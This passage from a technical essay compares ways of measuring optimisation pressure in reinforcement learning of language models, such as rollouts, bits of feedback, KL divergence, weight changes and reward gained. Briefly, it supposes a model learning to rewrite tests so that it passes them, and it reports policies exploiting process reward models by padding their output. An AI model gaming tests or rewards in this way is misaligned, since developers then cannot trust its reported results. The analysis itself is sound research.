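Counting rollouts can still be misleading. One pass through the 144,000 questions in the *DeepSeekMath* pool, at 64 rollouts each, would total 9.2 million. By this measure, a run that raised accuracy on MATH by five points would have applied more pressure than the run that produced R1-Zero.

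Rollouts also differ in how much the model can learn from them. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) compared two rewards for training a model to sort words into categories. With a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, matches were so rare that the average reward stayed near zero for 100,000 episodes. With a graded reward based on how close an answer was in meaning to a "parent" model's answer, the average rose from about 0.1 to between 0.35 and 0.5. The two averages are on different scales, but only the model trained with the graded reward made steady progress.

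### Updates

Counting optimiser steps, each of which changes the parameters once, leaves out rollouts that the developer discarded before training. But steps have no standard size. Suppose that a policy learns from one response y to a problem x, with advantage A and a small learning rate η. The step changes the log-probability of a response y′ to another problem x′ by roughly

Δ log π(y′|x′) ≈ η × A × K,

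where K is the dot product of the gradients of the two log-probabilities. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) interprets K as a model-specific measure of how similar the two cases are. If K is ten times as large in one model as in another, the same step has ten times the effect on y′.

Multiplying the number of steps by the learning rate wouldn't fix this. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original parameters and trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each weight matrix. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. In supervised runs on 14 models, the best rate also depended on model width differently for Qwen and Llama.

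Step counts also depend on batch size. R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per step. With 2,048 per step, the same number of rollouts would have produced a quarter as many steps, so measuring pressure by steps would give a quarter of the value.

Developers can also reuse samples. If they make four updates from each batch instead of one, the number of updates quadruples without any new rewards. The later updates use responses from a slightly older policy, and GRPO's clipping blocks some of the change. A repeated update therefore usually adds less than a fresh one, by an amount that depends on the clipping limit and the learning rate.

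### One bit per episode

Counting information is a more ambitious idea. Thinking Machines argues that policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, receive only about one bit per episode. The argument goes as follows:

1. The policy doesn't know the reward function, so each scored rollout is a message about it.
2. The update from a rollout is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability multiplied by its advantage.
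3. The gradient depends on the model and the rollout, both of which existed before the scorer did anything. Only the advantage carries new information about the reward.
4. Calculations can't add information that their inputs lack. If the advantage can take B different values, the update therefore carries at most log₂ B bits about the reward.

With a single pass/fail result, that is at most one bit, even though the gradient has billions of entries.

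Thinking Machines' run on the MATH dataset used about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each, so it provided at most 320,000 bits of feedback. The smallest LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, at rank 1, has about 3 million parameters. If the estimate is right, this adapter should have ample room to store everything the model learns from RL. Thinking Machines tested this on MATH and GSM8K, trying a range of learning rates for each adapter size. Even rank-1 adapters reached the same peak reward as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. Training a Qwen3 model on a larger and harder dataset gave similar results.

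These experiments fit the argument, but they don't show how many bits the model learns per episode. The article cites earlier work showing that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter could hold 6 million bits, or almost 19 per episode, so the result might well have been the same if each episode had taught the model ten bits.

The true figure may also be well below one bit per rollout. In *sft v rl*, Hernandez (2025) analysed a toy problem with one correct answer. Once the learner knows which answer is correct, it can predict the reward of every rollout in a group, so K rollouts reveal at most log₂(K + 1) bits in total. For 32 rollouts, that is about 5 bits instead of 32. If the same limit applied to the MATH run, it would lower the ceiling from 320,000 bits to about 50,000.

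### Pass rates and bits per FLOP

A pass/fail reward delivers a full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely. If the policy passes with probability p, the average information per rollout is at most the entropy of the reward:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit when the pass rate p is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. A success at p = 0.01 carries 6.6 bits, but 99 rollouts in 100 fail, and each failure carries almost no information. If every MATH problem had a pass rate of 1%, the whole run could provide at most about 26,000 bits.

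A model's average pass rate isn't enough to calculate how many bits of feedback it gets. A model that passes every problem half the time gets up to one bit per rollout. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others has the same average but gets no bits, because every group of rollouts has zero variance in reward.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel combines information with compute in a simple product:

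bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample.

The table applies it to a hypothetical model with 8 billion parameters, using the earlier rule of 8 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and training.

| Rollout length | Pass rate | Rollouts per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Maximum bits per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 tokens | 0.5 | 6,250 | 6,250 |
| 2,500 tokens | 0.01 | 6,250 | 505 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.5 | 1,563 | 1,563 |
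| 10,000 tokens | 0.01 | 1,563 | 126 |

With the same model size and compute, the maximum varies about fiftyfold. Two model families could easily differ this much if one produced longer responses and solved fewer of the problems.

Patel also compares RL with supervised learning, which reveals the correct answer and so provides −log₂ p bits. On his chart, RL provides more information than supervised learning once the pass rate exceeds 50%. A comment under his post correctly objects that the two methods should provide the same amount if there are only two possible answers. Anyone who knows the correct answer also knows whether a guess was correct, so on average supervised learning can't provide less information than RL. Patel's mistake is to compare the surprise of one particular answer with an average over outcomes. This affects his comparison of the two methods but not H(p) as a limit for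 RL.

### Ord's comparison with pretraining

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of RL than from an hour of pretraining. He thinks each token offers about 3 bits for most of pretraining. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens before it gets one bit, and a model working on a long software task might write a million. These figures give ratios of at least 30,000 and 3 million, so his published range is somewhat low.

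Ord checks the 3-bit figure by assuming that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters of roughly 30 bits each and trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. Assuming 30 bits per parameter favours pretraining. At 2 bits per parameter, the figure that Thinking Machines cites, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token, which is still 2,000 times the ceiling for RL with 10,000-token rollouts.

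Differences within RL matter more for comparing families. Two models with the same size, RL compute and pass rate could differ a hundredfold in how many bits of feedback they received, because one trained on mathematics and the other on long software tasks.

Ord presents these figures as upper limits, since a model may not learn all the information in the feedback. He also notes that some bits are more useful than others. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but the exact wording of a hasty internet comment usually isn't.

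### Are RL's bits worth more?

In July 2026, Beren Millidge published a reply to Ord and Patel that focused on this difference in value. RL can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, which is hard to explain by the number of bits alone. Millidge argues that RL's few bits are all about success at the task, whereas most of pretraining's bits are about incidental details of the text, which are noise for that task and can obscure the useful signal. He points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses gives it feedback on every token, yet usually works less well than RL.

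Millidge doesn't dispute the bit count. He accepts that RL provides little information and can't teach a model a language from scratch. He thinks RL works on language models because pretraining has already brought them within a few bits of the desired behaviour.

Some experiments support him. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on responses the model had written itself. On average, such data contain nothing new for the model to learn, but training on them lowered its instruction-following score at every practical learning rate, apparently because the model learned random quirks of a finite sample.

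*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared RL and supervised fine-tuning with extremely small adapters. With only 13 trainable parameters, RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. We would expect this gap if supervised fine-tuning used some of the adapter's limited capacity on irrelevant details, but it could also have done worse because its examples weren't the model's own responses. The size of RL's gain is also uncertain, because a table in the same paper lists the model's score before training as 88.2%.

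Millidge's argument also depends on the reward being exactly what the developer wants. A bit of feedback can be fully informative about the reward but provide little information about the intended task. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, for example, Qwen's process reward model gave a very clear signal, and the policy learned to write one useless sentence.

### Denser feedback

On-policy distillation tests whether the sparse bits of RL are effective only because they are few and well aimed. If they were, adding more feedback wouldn't help much. The student model writes a response, as in RL, and a teacher model then scores every token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. A response of 10,000 tokens gets 10,000 scores instead of one. Hernandez shows that even pass/fail feedback on each of those tokens could carry up to 10,000 bits in total.

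Thinking Machines first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with ordinary RL on mathematics problems, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The student matched the teacher's final performance in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. More bits of feedback therefore help when they are useful bits, so Millidge's point about quality doesn't make quantity irrelevant. The compute saving excludes the RL run that created the teacher, which had to find the successful strategy before the student could copy it.

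The two models ended up with nearly the same policy, but the RL-trained model appears to have been under much more pressure if we measure by steps or compute. Counting bits of feedback would probably give the opposite result, because the student received feedback on every token.

Dense feedback doesn't always help more, though. In a Stanford student project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three kinds of feedback. Each run used GRPO for 100 steps of 16 rollouts. The base model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

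| Feedback | Scores per rollout | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 1 | +14.5 |
| Process reward model | 1 per reasoning step | +10.5 at its peak, then a collapse to near zero accuracy |
| Teacher model | 1 per token | +5.5 |

The first reward delivered at most 1,600 bits per run. The teacher scored up to 2.5 million tokens, but its gain was less than half that of the first reward. With the process reward, the policy could raise its advantage by writing more steps, and it eventually reached the length limit before giving an answer. The exact gains are uncertain because the runs were short and used only 100 test problems, but the ranking of the gains clearly doesn't follow the number of scores.

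The choice of teacher probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Thinking Machines' teacher was the student's own base model after RL, so its preferences differed from the student's mainly in ways that RL had rewarded. Gernitis used a larger general model that wrote much longer responses, so some of its scores would have reflected style. nrehiew's *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* describes this problem for a closely related method.

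Even for one method, the nominal count depends on software settings. In the Miles training framework (LMSYS, 2026), at each position the teacher can score either the token the student wrote or several candidates. With 20 candidates, the number of scores rises twentyfold. Ord notes that replacing a pass/fail reward with a 32-bit number raises the theoretical ceiling to 32 bits per episode, though the model may be able to use only a few of those bits.

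### From bits to behaviour

The figures so far count the bits that feedback can deliver, but the size of an adapter limits how many bits a model can absorb. Morris and colleagues' GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four samples per problem on each of three passes, so its rewards delivered up to 90,000 bits. The 13 trained parameters occupy only 208 bits.

A larger adapter doesn't guarantee better learning either. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) tested different LoRA ranks on Qwen3-8B with the same hard mathematics problems. Rank 1 scored 79.3%, rank 128 scored 4.7% and rank 256 scored 2.3%. Each result comes from a single run, and Thinking Machines saw no such collapse, so the cause may lie in the training settings. Still, the amount of feedback available can't explain such a large difference.

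The number of bits a model absorbs during RL is also an unreliable way to compare unrelated families. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses 3,984 numbers to describe an RL update to Qwen3.5-4B. Assuming 8 bits each for illustration, that is about 32,000 bits. But the numbers specify adjustments along directions calculated from the pretrained model's weights, so they are meaningful only in combination with those weights, which the count leaves out. An update of the same length for a Llama model would depend on different weights, and nothing ensures that it would change behaviour by the same amount.

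Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters each, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 74% on GSM8K and a Llama model of the same size reached 60%. These are final scores rather than gains, so some of that gap may have existed before RL.

Counting bits also doesn't explain why random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B so much more than the Llama models in Shao and colleagues' experiments. A count based on H(p) would give a reward set by a fair coin flip 1 bit, the maximum for a pass/fail reward, while a count of information about the correct answers would give it zero. Neither value accounts for the difference between the models.

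Bit counts can still be useful for comparing runs that use the same starting policy and the same kind of reward. Comparing runs across model families would require the pass rate on each problem throughout training, which none of the disclosures discussed earlier include.

Complete training logs wouldn't be enough either. Mao and colleagues' two OLMo checkpoints responded very differently to identical rollouts and rewards, with equal numbers of episodes, updates and bits of feedback. Equal counts therefore don't imply equal optimisation pressure even for two checkpoints of the same model, so they can't imply it for unrelated families.

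## Can distance from the starting model serve as a common scale?

KL divergence from the starting policy measures how much training changed the policy, whereas episodes, updates and bits of feedback measure what went into training. KL divergence could therefore detect a difference between Mao and colleagues' two OLMo checkpoints, which responded very differently to identical training.

### The case for KL divergence

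KL worked well as a measure in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. It rose steadily during each RL run, gave smooth curves for the gold score, and was almost the same for both policy sizes when the gold score peaked. They also varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that a stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, but runs at the same KL had the same gold score whatever the penalty. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

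KL can also predict some effects of training across different methods. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They used GRPO for some runs and supervised fine-tuning for others, then measured forgetting on unrelated benchmarks. A single curve based on KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a toy task, where a small network labelled handwritten digits as odd or even, the figure was 96%.

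Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to work out which set of correct answers lay closest to the starting policy. A network fine-tuned on those answers forgot even less than one trained with RL, so the distance from the starting policy mattered more than the training method.

This is good evidence that KL measures change, but forgetting isn't the same as selection for reward. All the language models in the study started from the same policy. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated KL in the opposite direction from Gao and colleagues, with the starting policy first. The two directions gave 0.51 and 0.37 nats in the earlier yes/no example, so values from the two papers aren't on the same scale.

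### Best-of-n sampling and RL

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. The model's parameters stay the same, but the procedure as a whole has a new distribution over responses. If no two responses tie, we can calculate its KL from the starting policy exactly:

1. Let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1.
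2. For the best of n responses, u has density n × u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 responses must all score lower.
3. The KL is the average of the logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).
4. For the best of n, log u averages −1/n, so KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

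Increasing the number of responses sampled in best-of-n from 1,000 to 60,000 adds only about 4 nats of KL. RL without a KL penalty moves much further from the starting model, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and also needed more KL before it overoptimised. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different algorithms optimise.

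The formula for best-of-n also depends on the type of reward. With a pass/fail verifier, many responses tie. If the starting policy passes half the time, best-of-n can move at most 0.69 nats from that policy, however large n is.

A later theoretical paper, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026), compared best-of-n with an ideal form of RL that finds the policy with the highest expected reward within a fixed KL limit. For single-step outputs, the two give identical distributions only if the share of responses below a given reward rises exponentially with that reward, up to some maximum reward.

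As outputs get longer, the KL between the two distributions, divided by the length, tends to zero under broader conditions. Each token must depend only on a limited stretch of earlier text, the total reward must be a sum of rewards for neighbouring steps, and the number of samples must grow exponentially with length.

That last condition is hard to meet. With a budget of 0.01 nats per token, best-of-n would need about 150 samples for a 500-token response, but about 10⁸⁷ for a 20,000-token one.

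The theory also helps interpret the gap Gao and colleagues found. At any given KL, ideal RL earns at least as much proxy reward as best-of-n, by definition. Their actual RL runs earned much less, so much of their KL must have come from changes that the proxy reward didn't require. How much of a run's KL is surplus will depend on the recipe, so restricting the comparison to models trained with RL doesn't solve the problem.

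### Change that the reward didn't select for

Gao and colleagues give two reasons for their warning. The first is that a policy can change in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. KL is exactly the sum of two parts, one from changes in how often each reward occurs and one from changes among responses with the same reward. In the earlier example of two invented models, all of Model B's KL came from the first part, and nearly all of Model A's came from the second.

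Something similar may have happened in real training runs on three model families. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on GSM8K for 300 steps, with LoRA adapters of different ranks. KL was roughly ten times as high with ranks of 64 or more as with ranks of 16 or less. This table shows accuracy for the runs without a KL penalty.

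| Model | GSM8K accuracy, rank 4 | GSM8K accuracy, rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.0% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | 48.2% | 52.3% |

Only Gemma's accuracy rose noticeably with rank. Morris and colleagues list a score of 76.0% for the same Qwen model before any RL, so Rottman and colleagues' training may hardly have improved it. The two teams may have tested the model differently, but much of the extra KL probably brought no gain in accuracy.

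Rottman and colleagues also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on the Gemma model. Full fine-tuning moved the policy at least ten times as far from the starting model. Without a KL penalty, the fully fine-tuned model's reward fell to zero by the end of training, while the adapter's was just under 4. The collapsed run had been under far more pressure as measured by KL. Each of these results comes from a single random seed, so the exact differences are uncertain.

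### Small changes with large effects

The second reason is that a small, well-targeted change can have a large effect on behaviour. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with RL. The team measured how much RL had changed the next-token probabilities at each position in the trained models' responses. The probabilities had hardly changed at more than 83% of positions with the DAPO recipe, and at more than 98% with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe.

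The team then let the original model write solutions but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL-trained model's choices. As the number of replacements increased, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. Replacing a similarly small number of tokens in the trained model's solutions with the original model's choices brought accuracy back down to the original level. Most of the benefit of RL therefore depended on a few token choices per response.

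The problem is worse for behaviour that appears on only a few prompts. Suppose that RL teaches a model to rewrite tests whenever it can edit them, which is possible on one prompt in 1,000. If the probability of cheating on those prompts rises from 1% to 99%, the KL is 4.5 nats on those prompts but 0.0045 averaged over all prompts. Another model might learn to open 90% of its responses with a greeting that it used to use in half of them. Its average KL would be 0.37 nats, about 80 times the first model's, even though hardly anyone would care about the change.

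That average also depends on which prompts a researcher uses. If none of the prompts included editable tests, the first model's KL would be zero. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the task they trained on, which is sensible for one model, but two developers will usually have trained on different tasks.

### Different starting policies

The matching peaks for Gao and colleagues' two policy sizes are probably the best evidence that KL could serve as a common scale across models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later reported a stronger effect of size. It covers Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two similar methods, which train a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

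Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with seven settings for how strongly training held the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. As KL increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell, much as the gold score had. Gao and colleagues' equation for RL fitted the results well, although a simple quadratic in the square root of KL fitted them about as well. Overoptimisation can therefore follow a similar curve even without an explicit reward model.

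However, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its starting point than the larger ones at the same settings, and began to overoptimise almost immediately. Adding a correction for response length also changed the relationship between KL and win rate for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Rafailov and colleagues used a different training method and a different measure of quality, so their results don't directly contradict those of Gao and colleagues. But even within the Pythia family, a given KL didn't mean the same thing for all three models.

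With unrelated families, researchers also have to decide which checkpoint counts as the start. Suppose a base model answers yes to a question 50% of the time, supervised fine-tuning raises this to 80%, and RL raises it to 90%. The final policy is 0.37 nats from the base model but only 0.04 nats from the fine-tuned one. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, while many other developers fine-tune first. Measuring each model from the start of its own RL stage would therefore use different kinds of checkpoint, with different amounts of earlier training.

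The choice of starting model matters even more if earlier fine-tuning data came from models trained with RL. For MAI-Thinking-1, KL measured from the start of the final RL stage would leave out what the model had learned from the three specialists' outputs.

Some recipes also change the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which scores on a coding benchmark suddenly dropped. In other cases, progress stalled and KL rose sharply. The remedy was to make the current policy the new reference and reset the optimiser's state. The recipe in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaces the reference at regular intervals, so that the penalty limits sudden changes without keeping the policy near its starting point.

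When a developer resets the reference model, the KL in the training log starts again from zero. Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of KL adds up over a run. Under that assumption, if a policy ends 36 nats from where it started and the developer reset the reference twice at equal distances, the square root of KL is 6 for the whole run and 2 for each of the three parts. The log would show 4 nats at the end of each part, or 12 in total. A researcher could measure the full 36 nats with the original checkpoint, but not from the published log alone.

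### Response length, tokenisers and closed models

A language model's KL also depends on the length of its responses. Tang and Munos (2025) explain in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the KL for a whole response is the expected sum of the KL values for its tokens. An average of 0.01 nats per token gives 5 nats over 500 tokens and 200 nats over 20,000. The first total is less than the KL of best-of-1,000 sampling and the second is 20 times that of best-of-60,000, even though the average KL per token is the same.

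Dividing by the number of tokens creates the opposite problem, because RL changes a few tokens much more than the rest. Suppose two models each make 50 important decisions per response, and RL shifts only those decisions, by 0.1 nats each. Both models have a total KL of 5 nats. If the first writes 500 tokens and the second writes 20,000, the first model's average per token is 40 times as high. Neither the total nor the average is right for every case.

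Differences between tokenisers add a smaller distortion when distance is measured per token. If one family's tokeniser splits a response into 400 tokens and another's splits it into 500, a total distance of 5 nats is 0.0125 nats per token for the first and 0.01 for the second.

For many of the models people most want to compare, none of these figures is available. Calculating KL requires the probabilities that the trained and starting policies both give to the same responses. Developers of closed models generally don't provide full token probabilities, and they don't release the checkpoint from which RL began. Partial probabilities from the finished model wouldn't be enough without that checkpoint.

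### Estimating KL

Even when researchers have both policies' probabilities, they have to estimate KL from samples because they can't add up a term for every possible response. Tang and Munos compare three common estimates. The table shows each one for the yes/no example, in which RL raised the probability of yes from 0.5 to 0.9 and the true KL is 0.37 nats. P is the trained policy's probability for the sampled answer, and Q is the starting policy's.

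| Estimate from one sample | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(P/Q) | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| log(P/Q) + Q/P − 1 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |
| ½ × (log(P/Q))² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |

The first two estimates are correct on average, though single samples can be far off. The third works well when the two policies are close, but here it is more than a fifth too low.

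These estimates cause a bigger problem when developers use them as a penalty during training. Tang and Munos point out that a correct estimate of KL doesn't necessarily give a correct gradient. Differentiating the first estimate directly gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but doesn't keep the policy close to the starting model. The second estimate gives the gradient for KL in the opposite direction. The third measures KL incorrectly but gives the correct gradient for a single output. When programs apply these penalties token by token, they also ignore how an early token affects the KL of later ones.

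Tang and Munos found such code in widely used open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. Rottman and colleagues also used the second estimate, and acknowledge the problem. Two developers could therefore report the same penalty strength but restrain their policies by quite different amounts. These errors make the penalty strength in a recipe an unreliable guide to how far the policy moved, although anyone can still measure KL correctly after training.

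### Distance in weights

Another option is to compare the model's weights before and after RL. For open models, this needs no prompts, sampled responses or probability estimates, but it is less informative about behaviour.

The simplest way to measure this distance is to count how many numbers training had to adjust. Morris and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a very short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices turned into small adjustments spread across the model's weight matrices. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks after RL.

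| Model | Before RL | About 200 trained parameters | About 100,000 trained parameters | All parameters trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

The two 7B models have the same number of weights, and Morris and colleagues trained exactly 196 parameters in each for the third column. The Instruct model made 87% of the gain it made with full training, but the Math model made only 29% of its gain. These percentages are approximate because the first and last columns come from an earlier paper, but updates of the same size clearly had very different effects on two models from one family. Larger models also generally needed fewer trained parameters to come close to their best performance, so a smaller update doesn't imply a smaller change in behaviour.

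When developers train all of a model's weights with RL, many end up almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after RL or preference training such as DPO. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread across many layers, and training only those weights produced almost the same model as training all the weights.

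The share of changed weights would be a poor measure of pressure. It was 31.5% for DeepSeekMath's 7-billion-parameter model and 14.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which would suggest that the smaller model was under more than twice as much pressure. But R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, so about 94 billion of its weights changed, compared with about 2.2 billion in DeepSeekMath. Counting weights instead of percentages therefore reverses the ranking, and neither measure accounts for what the changes did.

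Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), this format loses any update smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A typical RL update of 0.000003 would visibly change only weights smaller than about 0.0008 in one step. Larger weights can still change later, because the training software keeps a more precise copy in which small updates build up. The paper also cites Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

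*The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that RL consistently changes some weights less than others, and that rounding only makes this pattern more visible. Both accounts could be partly right. Either way, the number of changed weights depends on the number format, the learning rate and the size of the weights before RL.

Weight changes can still help order checkpoints within a run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that RL changed more of the weights as training continued, but that updates from different RL runs didn't settle on shared directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that when two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. These findings are compatible because two runs can change the same weights in different directions. Two policies can therefore be equally far from the same starting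 weights and still have learned different things.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the size, sparsity or rank of weight changes could predict forgetting. None predicted it consistently, even though the models being compared had the same starting point. KL predicted forgetting much better.

Llama and Qwen models can have different numbers of layers and differently shaped matrices, so a weight in one has no counterpart in the other. The scale of the weights is also partly arbitrary. In some pairs of connected layers, doubling every weight in the first layer and halving every weight in the second leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Training would then have to move the first layer's weights twice as far to produce the same change in behaviour by adjusting that layer. Two models could therefore behave identically both before and after RL and still differ in how far their weights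 moved.

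## Can the reward gained serve as a common scale?

KL divergence includes changes that the reward didn't select for, so an alternative is to measure how much the reward rose during training. This is close to optimisation pressure in the sense of selection. In the earlier invented example, Models A and B used the same compute, but Model A's pass rate rose by 2 percentage points and Model B's by 30, so this measure correctly ranks Model B higher.

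### The proxy score

Gao and colleagues suggest using the proxy score itself as a measure of optimisation, since training directly maximises it. Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL made the curves for RL and best-of-n look much more alike. Early on, RL still needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked higher. Equal gains in proxy score therefore didn't mean equal gains in gold score, even with the same reward model and starting policy.

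A reward model's scores also have no natural zero or unit. Gao and colleagues shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, then rescaled the proxies to match the gold model's preferences. Two developers whose reward models were trained on different people's choices have no gold model to match. If one developer multiplied every reward by ten, the gain would be ten times as large, even though GRPO would cancel the change during training by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

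Expressing each gain in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores removes the units, but the result still depends on how the scores are distributed. A response two standard deviations above average is in the top 2.3% if the scores follow a normal distribution, but in the top 5% if they follow an exponential one.

The reward gained also depends on how much room a policy has to improve. The larger of Gao and colleagues' two policies started with a higher gold score and gained less before its peak. Judging by that gain, we would conclude that the larger policy had been under less pressure, even though both policies had exploited the reward model to about the same extent.

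### Bits of selection

An older proposal avoids reward units by using only the ranking of outcomes. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how small a target an optimiser has hit:

1. Rank all possible outcomes from worst to best.
2. Find the probability that a process without optimisation would do at least as well as the outcome achieved.
3. Take the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. The result is the optimisation power in bits.

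Yudkowsky's baseline is a random draw from the space of outcomes, but for RL we can use the starting policy instead. For a model that always solves a task after training, the measure is then 6 bits if its starting pass rate was 1/64 and 1 bit if it was 1/2. Two models with perfect final scores can therefore differ sixfold on this measure.

The measure works less well when a policy passes only some of the time. Every outcome is at least as good as a failure, so a failure counts as 0 bits. A policy that passes with probability q averages q × log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the starting pass rate. With p = 1/2, the starting policy averages 0.5 bits before any training.

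Bits of selection also don't measure how hard something was to achieve. A commenter on the essay compared writing 10 million identical bits with writing 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, so producing one counts as 9,999,999 bits of selection. The song counts as fewer because many more strings would qualify, yet a few lines of code can solve the first task and not the second. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who could only try random strings and learn whether they passed.

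Similarly, suppose two models start RL with a pass rate of 1/64, one because it rarely puts its answer in the required box and the other because it rarely finds the right argument. If both end at 100%, both get 6 bits of selection, although the first probably needed only a few updates, so bits of selection don't measure effort. Another commenter separates power from effort and notes that people often mean effort by "optimisation pressure".

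### The least KL that could produce the gain

For partial success, a better measure is the smallest KL divergence that could have raised the pass rate from p to q. The KL from a starting policy is the sum of two parts, as explained earlier: one from changes in how often each reward occurs, and one from changes among responses with the same reward. The second part can't be negative. It is zero if training multiplies the probability of every correct response by one factor and the probability of every wrong response by another. The minimum is therefore the first part alone:

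KL_min = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This agrees with a more general result. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that the policy with the highest expected reward for a given KL can be found by multiplying each response's starting probability by e^(β × reward), then rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. With a pass/fail reward, all correct responses get the same multiplier.

Raising the pass rate to 0.9 takes at least 3.42 nats from a starting rate of 1/64, but only 0.37 from 1/2. If q is 1, the formula reduces to ln(1/p), which is Yudkowsky's measure in nats. If q equals p, it gives zero, as it should for a model that training hasn't changed. The formula is also positive when the pass rate falls, so a researcher has to record the direction separately.

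Efficiency is the minimum KL needed divided by the KL used. In the earlier example, Model B used 0.18 nats and needed all of it, so its efficiency was 100%. Model A used 0.48 nats but needed only about 0.002, so its efficiency was about 0.5%.

This ratio has no units, but it depends on response length. In the earlier example, the same average drift per token came to 5 nats for short responses and 200 nats for long ones. If two models with those totals had both gone from 1/64 to 0.9, their efficiencies would be 68% and 1.7%. A low efficiency could also mean that the developer rewarded something else, such as a readable format, so the remaining KL isn't necessarily waste.

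### Averages over many problems

So far, p and q have referred to a single problem. Using average pass rates instead can badly understate the selection. Suppose that the average rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in two models:

- **First model:** every problem goes from 0.5 to 0.7. The minimum KL is 0.08 nats per problem.
- **Second model:** half of the problems stay at 0.99, and the other half go from 0.01 to 0.41. The minimum KL averages 0.61 nats per problem.

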